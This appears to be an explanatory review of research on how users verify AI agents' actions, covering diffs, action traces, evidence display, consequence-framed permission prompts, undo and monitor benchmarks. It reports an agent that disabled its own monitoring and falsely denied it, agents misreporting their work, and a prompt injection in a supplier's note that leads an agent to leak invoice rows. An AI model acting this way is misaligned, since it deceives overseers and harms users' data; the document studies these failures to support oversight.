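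Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who used agents nearly every day, and all of them had difficulty reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 when it should have been 2,000. Another found that a single wrong condition in the code had invalidated an entire experiment, and noticed only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious. In both cases, the person had to suspect an error before they could ask about it. People who tried the early version of Pista had the same problem.

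Users also ask many questions about general concepts, such as "What is a deep learning model?" These made up 87 of the 358 questions that people asked the two chatbots in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. People may need the answers before they can ask anything more specific, but the answers don't expose an error in a particular piece of work.

Atlas draws the run as a tree to reduce this problem. The branches show which directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, and the tree includes a recorded reason for each one it ruled out. Users can then ask about a direction the agent ruled out without having to guess that it existed. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one long run with Atlas and one with an ordinary chat workspace. They reported that the agent's decisions were clearer and the work less demanding with Atlas. Both versions gave access to the full transcript, so the study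 compares the tree and other displays more than questioning. The benefits are also self-reported, and in the loan experiment people's own ratings would have been a poor guide to whether they could spot bad advice.

### An answer can be as unfaithful as the original note

Even a well-chosen question may get a false answer, because the model writes its reply after it has acted. If the original note left out what really influenced the action, the reply may leave it out too.

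A leading question makes this worse, so it is safer to ask "why did you leave out those rows?" than "did you leave them out because they were duplicates?" Either way, the user can check whether the rows were duplicates. That would show whether removing them was justified, but not whether the agent removed them for that reason.

Models sometimes give false or misleading answers about serious matters. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that an agent had weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a model's conduct in a test did not match its judgement of an attack when asked about it separately. When asked, the model often judged that the attack would be harmful.

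These cases show that asking an agent what it did, or whether it would do something, is no substitute for a record that the agent can't rewrite. They don't show how often agents give false answers to ordinary questions.

Questions are safer when they make the agent or the user check the evidence. In the pizza order, an agent asked "Did you add all three items?" would have said yes if it answered from its faulty log. Asking it to open the cart and show the contents would have revealed only two items.

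## What a user needs in order to check an action

Opening the cart would not have shown whether the restaurant had a cheaper deal, or whether the user could still cancel after paying. An action raises several questions, and they need different kinds of evidence. Going by the studies so far, a user may need:

- the operation that the agent performed, from a source other than the agent
- the alternatives it had and the assumptions it made
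- the source evidence, in the state in which the agent found it
- what the agent looked for and did not find
- the consequences of the action
- a way to correct or undo it

Researchers have tested some of these needs in controlled comparisons. The evidence for others is mostly what users ask for and what goes wrong when those needs aren't met.

### The operation the agent performed

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents for cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect. A language model found 6,623 such cases and sorted them into 23 categories. In 679 of them (10%), the agent misreported its own actions. One agent reported a change to 15 files, but its user later discovered that one was not up to date. People tend to post about memorable failures, so the 10% is not an estimate of how often agents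 misreport.

The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users. After an agent changed more than it should have, one of them began reading the diff before accepting any work. A diff lists the lines that differ between the old and new versions of a file. Ordinary software produces it by comparing the two versions, so it includes changes that the agent did not mention. The equivalent for a spreadsheet would be a list of changed cells with their old and new contents. Pista came close by displaying formulas and affected cells.

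A diff covers only files, but agents can also install programs, change settings and leave processes running. *What Did It Actually Do?* (Peng and Li, 2026) therefore presents AgentTrace, a design with five views: the order of the actions, the files and other resources the agent touched, the permissions it used, what triggered each action, and the changes that remain after the task. Twelve people reviewed three scenarios with a mockup of AgentTrace and with a chat summary plus a simplified log. In one scenario, the agent completed its task but left a network port open and a process running in the background.

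With AgentTrace, participants answered 84.7% of factual questions about the agent's actions correctly, compared with 61.3% without it. They spotted more of the planted risks (3.8 on a scale of 0 to 5, compared with 2.1) and made better plans for cleaning up (3.4 out of 4, compared with 1.6). These differences are large, but the comparison log was simplified, so AgentTrace may have helped by giving people more facts rather than by arranging them better. Peng and Li did not report how many harmless actions participants flagged as risky.

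### The alternatives and the assumptions

Sabouri and colleagues found that people who tried the early version of Pista could not tell why the agent had picked one option over others. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a checklist that listed assumptions, but participants found no more errors with it than without it. An assumption may be more useful if the user can see how much depends on it.

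*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had to choose the best setting for a program that sorts items into two classes. The plan mentioned two measures, accuracy and recall (the share of wanted items that the program finds), but did not prioritize either.

| Setting | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
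| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Codex chose 0.7 without asking. When the researchers added software that made it review its plan for unsettled choices, it asked the user, who also preferred accuracy. The agent had guessed correctly for this user, but someone screening for a disease would probably have wanted the other setting. Either user could decide in a few seconds from these four numbers.

Somebody or something has to notice the choice first. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to measure whether a second model, acting as a monitor, can find choices that the user never saw. It has three parts, each with 100 software examples:

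- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted a few requirements from a task document. The monitor has to find behaviour in the finished code that the document no longer mentions.
- In SilentSwap, they changed five documented behaviours in the code in such a way that the existing tests still passed. A change of this kind might count near matches as correct where the document asks for exact ones.
- FeedbackTrace uses real conversations between programmers and coding agents, cut off just before the programmer objected to something. The monitor has to find the decision behind the objection.

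In FeedbackTrace, human reviewers marked the one or two passages that prove each decision. Eight models each cited at least one of these passages in 34% to 55% of the conversations, rising to between 37% and 61% when software first grouped the record by what the user had asked for, what the agent did and what it reported. The task was easier than real monitoring in one respect, because the instructions stated that every conversation contained such a decision. But the researchers had switched the models' reasoning off or set it to low, so the scores probably understate what these models can do.

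### The source evidence in its original state

A link to a web page is often poor evidence of what an agent saw. If the agent filtered and sorted a list of apartments, the link may open the same list without the filter or the sorting, and the user has to set them again. HANSEL, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, restores them. It works in four stages:

1. Software converts the agent's log into a standard sequence of steps and groups consecutive steps at the same address into pages.
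2. A language model, GPT-5.4, receives the user's request, the agent's answer and the pages. It selects the smallest set of pages that a person would need to trace the answer, and copies the exact search terms, filter settings or sentences that matter.
3. Software opens the selected pages in a live browser and repeats the agent's typing, clicks and scrolling until each page is in the state the agent reached.
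4. It highlights the copied items in red.

Because the pages are live, the user can also change them. In the Detroit example, they can replace Highland Park with Detroit without redoing the student filter and the sorting.

Selection is worthwhile because, in the 96 runs that the researchers marked by hand, only 3.09 of the 12.26 steps in an average run held evidence for the answer. The agent visited 5.18 pages per run, and 2.20 of those held evidence. HANSEL selected 227 pages in total, and the reviewers had marked 211. About 182 pages were in both sets, which gives

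precision = 182 / 227 ≈ 80.2%,

recall = 182 / 211 ≈ 86.3%.

Precision is the share of selected pages that held evidence, and recall is the share of evidence pages that HANSEL selected. HANSEL therefore selected about 45 pages that held no evidence and missed about 29 that did. Reviewers accepted 446 of the 532 copied items. Some of the others were the model's own reasoning, wrongly presented as text from the page.

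In the user study, 14 people each judged eight answers, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary chat display that had source links. Both displays also offered the list of the agent's steps.

| Measure | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers submitted | 42 of 56 | 46 of 56 |
| Where the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Where the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
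| Average time, correct answers only | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Effort, correct answers only (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

HANSEL reduced checking time by an estimated 43 seconds per trial for correct answers and 45 seconds per trial across all 112 trials, after adjustment for differences between tasks and people. It is still unknown whether HANSEL helps people find more errors (p = 0.29 for the difference in accuracy).

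In recordings of the sessions, people using the ordinary display often repeated the agent's search in their own browser, which may explain where the time went. In the trials they got right, people left the ordinary display in 40 of 42 and HANSEL in 23 of 46. But some participants only confirmed that the agent had taken the steps they expected, and accepted the answer without checking whether those steps were correct. A researcher was present and had asked for correct answers, so people may check less carefully at home.

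If the agent's error is on an evidence page that the user isn't shown, the chance of finding it by studying the displayed pages (d in the earlier checking rule) may fall to zero. If each evidence page has an 86.3% chance of appearing, independently of the others, a run with two such pages shows both only 0.863² ≈ 74% of the time.

An omission is easy to notice when it leaves part of the answer without a source, as when the agent calculates the saving from a museum pass but the display shows only the price of the pass and no ticket prices. A missing page is harder to notice when the answer looks complete without it. A product page with a price seems to support "this is the cheapest treadmill", even if the agent had also opened a page with a cheaper one. Users could see this in the full list of steps, but in the 46 trials that participants got right with HANSEL, they opened the list only five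 times. With the ordinary display, they opened it 33 times in 42 trials.

Live pages can also change after the agent's visit. If an apartment is no longer listed, the user can't tell whether the agent misread the page or the landlord found a tenant. A screenshot from the time of the visit would settle this, but the user can't click on it, so a good record would include both the screenshot and a link to the live page.

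### What the agent looked for and did not find

HANSEL instructs the model to leave out failed searches, abandoned plans and blocked pages. This makes sense for tracing how the agent reached its answer, but many answers also depend on what the agent did not find. One page can prove that an apartment has a student discount, but the claim that no other apartment is cheaper covers every other apartment on the site.

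Suppose an agent reports that a museum has no family discount. It may have read the full price list, or it may have given up on a discounts page that required a login. If the display leaves out blocked pages, the user can't tell from it which happened. Participants in the Magentic-UI study had this problem when they could check individual facts but not whether a search was complete.

A useful entry would list where the agent searched, its search terms, how many results it read, and any page it could not open. A user who sees "Read the first 20 of 140 results, sorted by relevance" can tell that the cheapest apartment may be among the other 120. The software can take most of this from the agent's action log. None of the studies here tested whether such entries help people catch errors.

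An empty display can also be informative. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia. The agent wrote that it was "Answering using domain knowledge", meaning from memory. HANSEL would therefore have no web pages to display, which would warn the user that nothing supports the answer.

### The consequences of the action

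An action can look harmless until the user knows what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but approving it would send the invoice rows the user wanted to withhold.

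The researchers tested four interfaces for presenting such requests with 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one interface and decided on six unsafe requests and six legitimate ones, for 960 decisions in total.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | Legitimate requests approved (of 120) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16 seconds |
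| Exact details of the action | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log in order of time | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33 seconds |

The last two interfaces contained identical facts, so comparing them tests the effect of organisation better than most studies of agents do. The consequence display quoted the user's restriction at the top. It stated just above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. It highlighted the two events behind this statement and left the user to judge whether the request broke the restriction.

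Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Organising those facts around the consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower (95% interval from 19.7 lower to 3.8 higher), and approvals of legitimate requests were 1.7 points lower (10.9 lower to 7.5 higher). On either measure, these results are consistent with a useful benefit, no benefit, or a small harm.

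Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, a far higher share than most users would see. If only 20 out of 1,000 requests were unsafe, and people approved the same shares of unsafe and legitimate requests as in the study, they would approve 11 unsafe requests and refuse about 82 legitimate ones with the short description. With the consequence display, they would approve about five and refuse about 139. Whether preventing six unsafe actions justifies 57 more unnecessary refusals depends on how much damage the actions would do. People might also become less careful if they rarely saw an unsafe request.

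The display did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such violations with each of the last two interfaces. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain and a small diagram of where the file came from might work better.

Every consequence statement in the study was correct. In real use, software would have to write these statements. The researchers tested a program that does this by recording which files the agent made from which others, without relying on the agent's own account. The program caught 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and returned "unknown" for the other six. It also raised false alarms on five of 120 legitimate requests. Of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, it caught 69 when the log was complete but only 51 when part of the log was missing.

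The separate "unknown" answer is worth copying. If a program treats missing evidence as a sign of safety, the user gets the same reassuring message whether the program checked and found no problem or could not check.

### A way to correct or undo the action

Finding an error is of little use if the user can't fix it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context from the changes the agent has made in the world. Software can always roll back the context by deleting its latest part. Changes to the world are only partly reversible. For example, deleting a sent email from the agent's context doesn't unsend it.

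Few systems offer any kind of undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories and other data between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covers. Some of those 27 describe systems that can only correct a stored fact, so even fewer can reverse an outside effect such as a payment.

Even an undo button may not work as the user expects. In experiments with files, databases and web browsers, Waghmare and Sufi (2026, *Can You Undo It?*) found that whether recovery worked depended on the earlier state the software had saved, any changes since, and the method of recovery. The sales sheet could have the same problem. To undo the filling, the software must know which 40 cells were blank. If a branch has since sent in its figures and someone has typed them over the estimates, a simple undo would delete those figures.

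Undo also affects when a user should check an action. It reduces the loss from an error, L in the checking rule, but only if the user notices the error while it can still be undone. The user has to check an irreversible action before the agent takes it.

Mittal and colleagues recommend interface features for each stage of a task. Before the agent starts, the interface could preview the whole task when the instructions are vague or the stakes are high. During the work, it could group actions by goal and point out changes to what the user agreed to. Afterwards, it could provide screenshots or short replays so that the user does not have to rely on the agent's report. These recommendations are sensible and match the problems users described, but the researchers did not test them.

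### A record for the filled blanks

The agent in the sales sheet wrote "Filled missing values so totals are complete." If the sales are in rows 2 to 101 of column C and the median of the recorded figures is 40, a record that lets the user check this step could look like the one below.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Operation | Entered 50 in the blank cells of column C. The value is the result of =AVERAGE(C2:C101), which skips blank cells. |
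| Rows affected | 40 rows, with a link to each cell. |
| Source of the rule | The agent's own choice. The instructions do not mention blanks. |
| Assumption | The blank rows had sales, about as large as the recorded ones. |
| Alternatives | Enter zero or leave the cells blank: total 3,000. Enter the median: total 4,600. Enter the average (chosen): total 5,000. |
| Looked for and not found | A reason for the blanks, in the sheet's notes and on its two other tabs. The agent had no access to the shop's calendar. |
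| Consequences | The total rises from 3,000 to 5,000. The forecast on the second tab uses this total. |
| Undo | Empties the 40 cells again, except any that someone has edited since. |

The user has to take very little of this on trust. Spreadsheet software can show the formula, the rows, the totals, the cells that depend on the total and the undo control without relying on the agent. The log shows where the agent searched. The agent only has to state its assumption and suggest alternatives, and a user can usually judge both.

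Entering zero and leaving the cells blank give the same total, so a user who only needs the total can ignore the difference. The difference matters to a user who needs the average, which is 30 per row with zeros and 50 with blanks.

| Question | Does the record settle it? |
|---|---|
| What did the agent enter, and where? | Yes |
| Did it calculate the average correctly? | Yes, the user can run the formula again |
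| How much of the total is an estimate? | Yes, 2,000 of 5,000 |
| Did the user ask for this rule? | Yes, the instructions contain no rule for blanks |
| Was the shop closed on those days? | No, but the owner may know |
| Have some branches not sent in their figures? | No, someone has to ask them |
| Is an estimate acceptable in this report? | No, it depends on what the report is for |
| Did the stated reason produce the choice? | No, but the user can correct the total without knowing |

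The right answer may not be on the list at all. Suppose the owner knows that the shop was closed on 25 of the 40 days and that a branch is late with its figures for the other 15. The best estimate is then

3,000 + 25 × 0 + 15 × 50 = 3,750.

None of the alternatives gives this total. The owner can work it out from the rows listed in the record. The owner also needs a way to correct some of those rows without undoing the whole step.

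This record is only an illustration, and nobody has tested whether it helps people find more errors. Some might take its neat layout as a sign that the work is correct, as people seem to have done with green ticks.

### Choosing the steps that need a record

Records like this give users more to read, and people already skip much of what agents write. The record for the blanks has more than 100 words, compared with seven in the original note. Reading it and thinking about the alternatives might take a minute, so a 12-step run with a record for every step would take 12 minutes to review.

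The usual reply is that only consequential steps need a full record. The earlier example of the checking rule supports this, since checking a routine step saved about half a minute on average and checking a real choice saved nearly five minutes. A record that takes a minute to read would therefore be worth reading for the three choices but not for the nine routine steps.

But someone has to identify those three, and the user can't do it from notes that make every step sound routine. The agent could, but it has already described one of its choices as filling in missing values. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, users expected the more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice, which suggests that the problem may be worst where it matters most. However, these users were rating written scenarios, so the survey didn't test what people actually notice.

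Software could select steps by a fixed rule, such as asking for approval before any action that is hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi tried a rule of this kind on 2,158 recorded runs. It stopped the harmful action in all 29 runs where they could identify one, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. It added only nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs. This is encouraging for actions such as payments and deletions, but the rule would not select the step that filled the blanks, which is easy to reverse but matters because of what the number means.

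A monitor must understand the task to find such choices, and current monitors raise many false alarms. Sun and colleagues gave three models 50 conversations that contained a decision the user should have heard about and 50 that did not. The table shows their results with the grouped record. The last column is calculated for a case where only one conversation in ten contains such a decision.

| Model | Flagged when it should | Flagged when it should not | Share of flags that would be right |
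|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% | 18% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% | 27% |

GPT-5.6 Luna missed little because it flagged nearly everything, so the user would still have to check nearly everything. GLM-5.3 was more selective, but it missed almost half of the decisions, and nearly three-quarters of its flags would still be unnecessary. Stronger models with reasoning switched on should do better, though Sun and colleagues did not test how much better.

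For calculations, a simpler method may be to have a spreadsheet work out the result under each alternative and flag a step only if the result changes a lot. Filling the blanks raises the total by two-thirds compared with entering zero, so that step would be flagged, while a change of font would not. Somebody still has to list the alternatives, though. If the agent never considered that the shop might have been closed, it might leave zero off the list, and the total would differ by only 8% between the remaining options, the average and the median.
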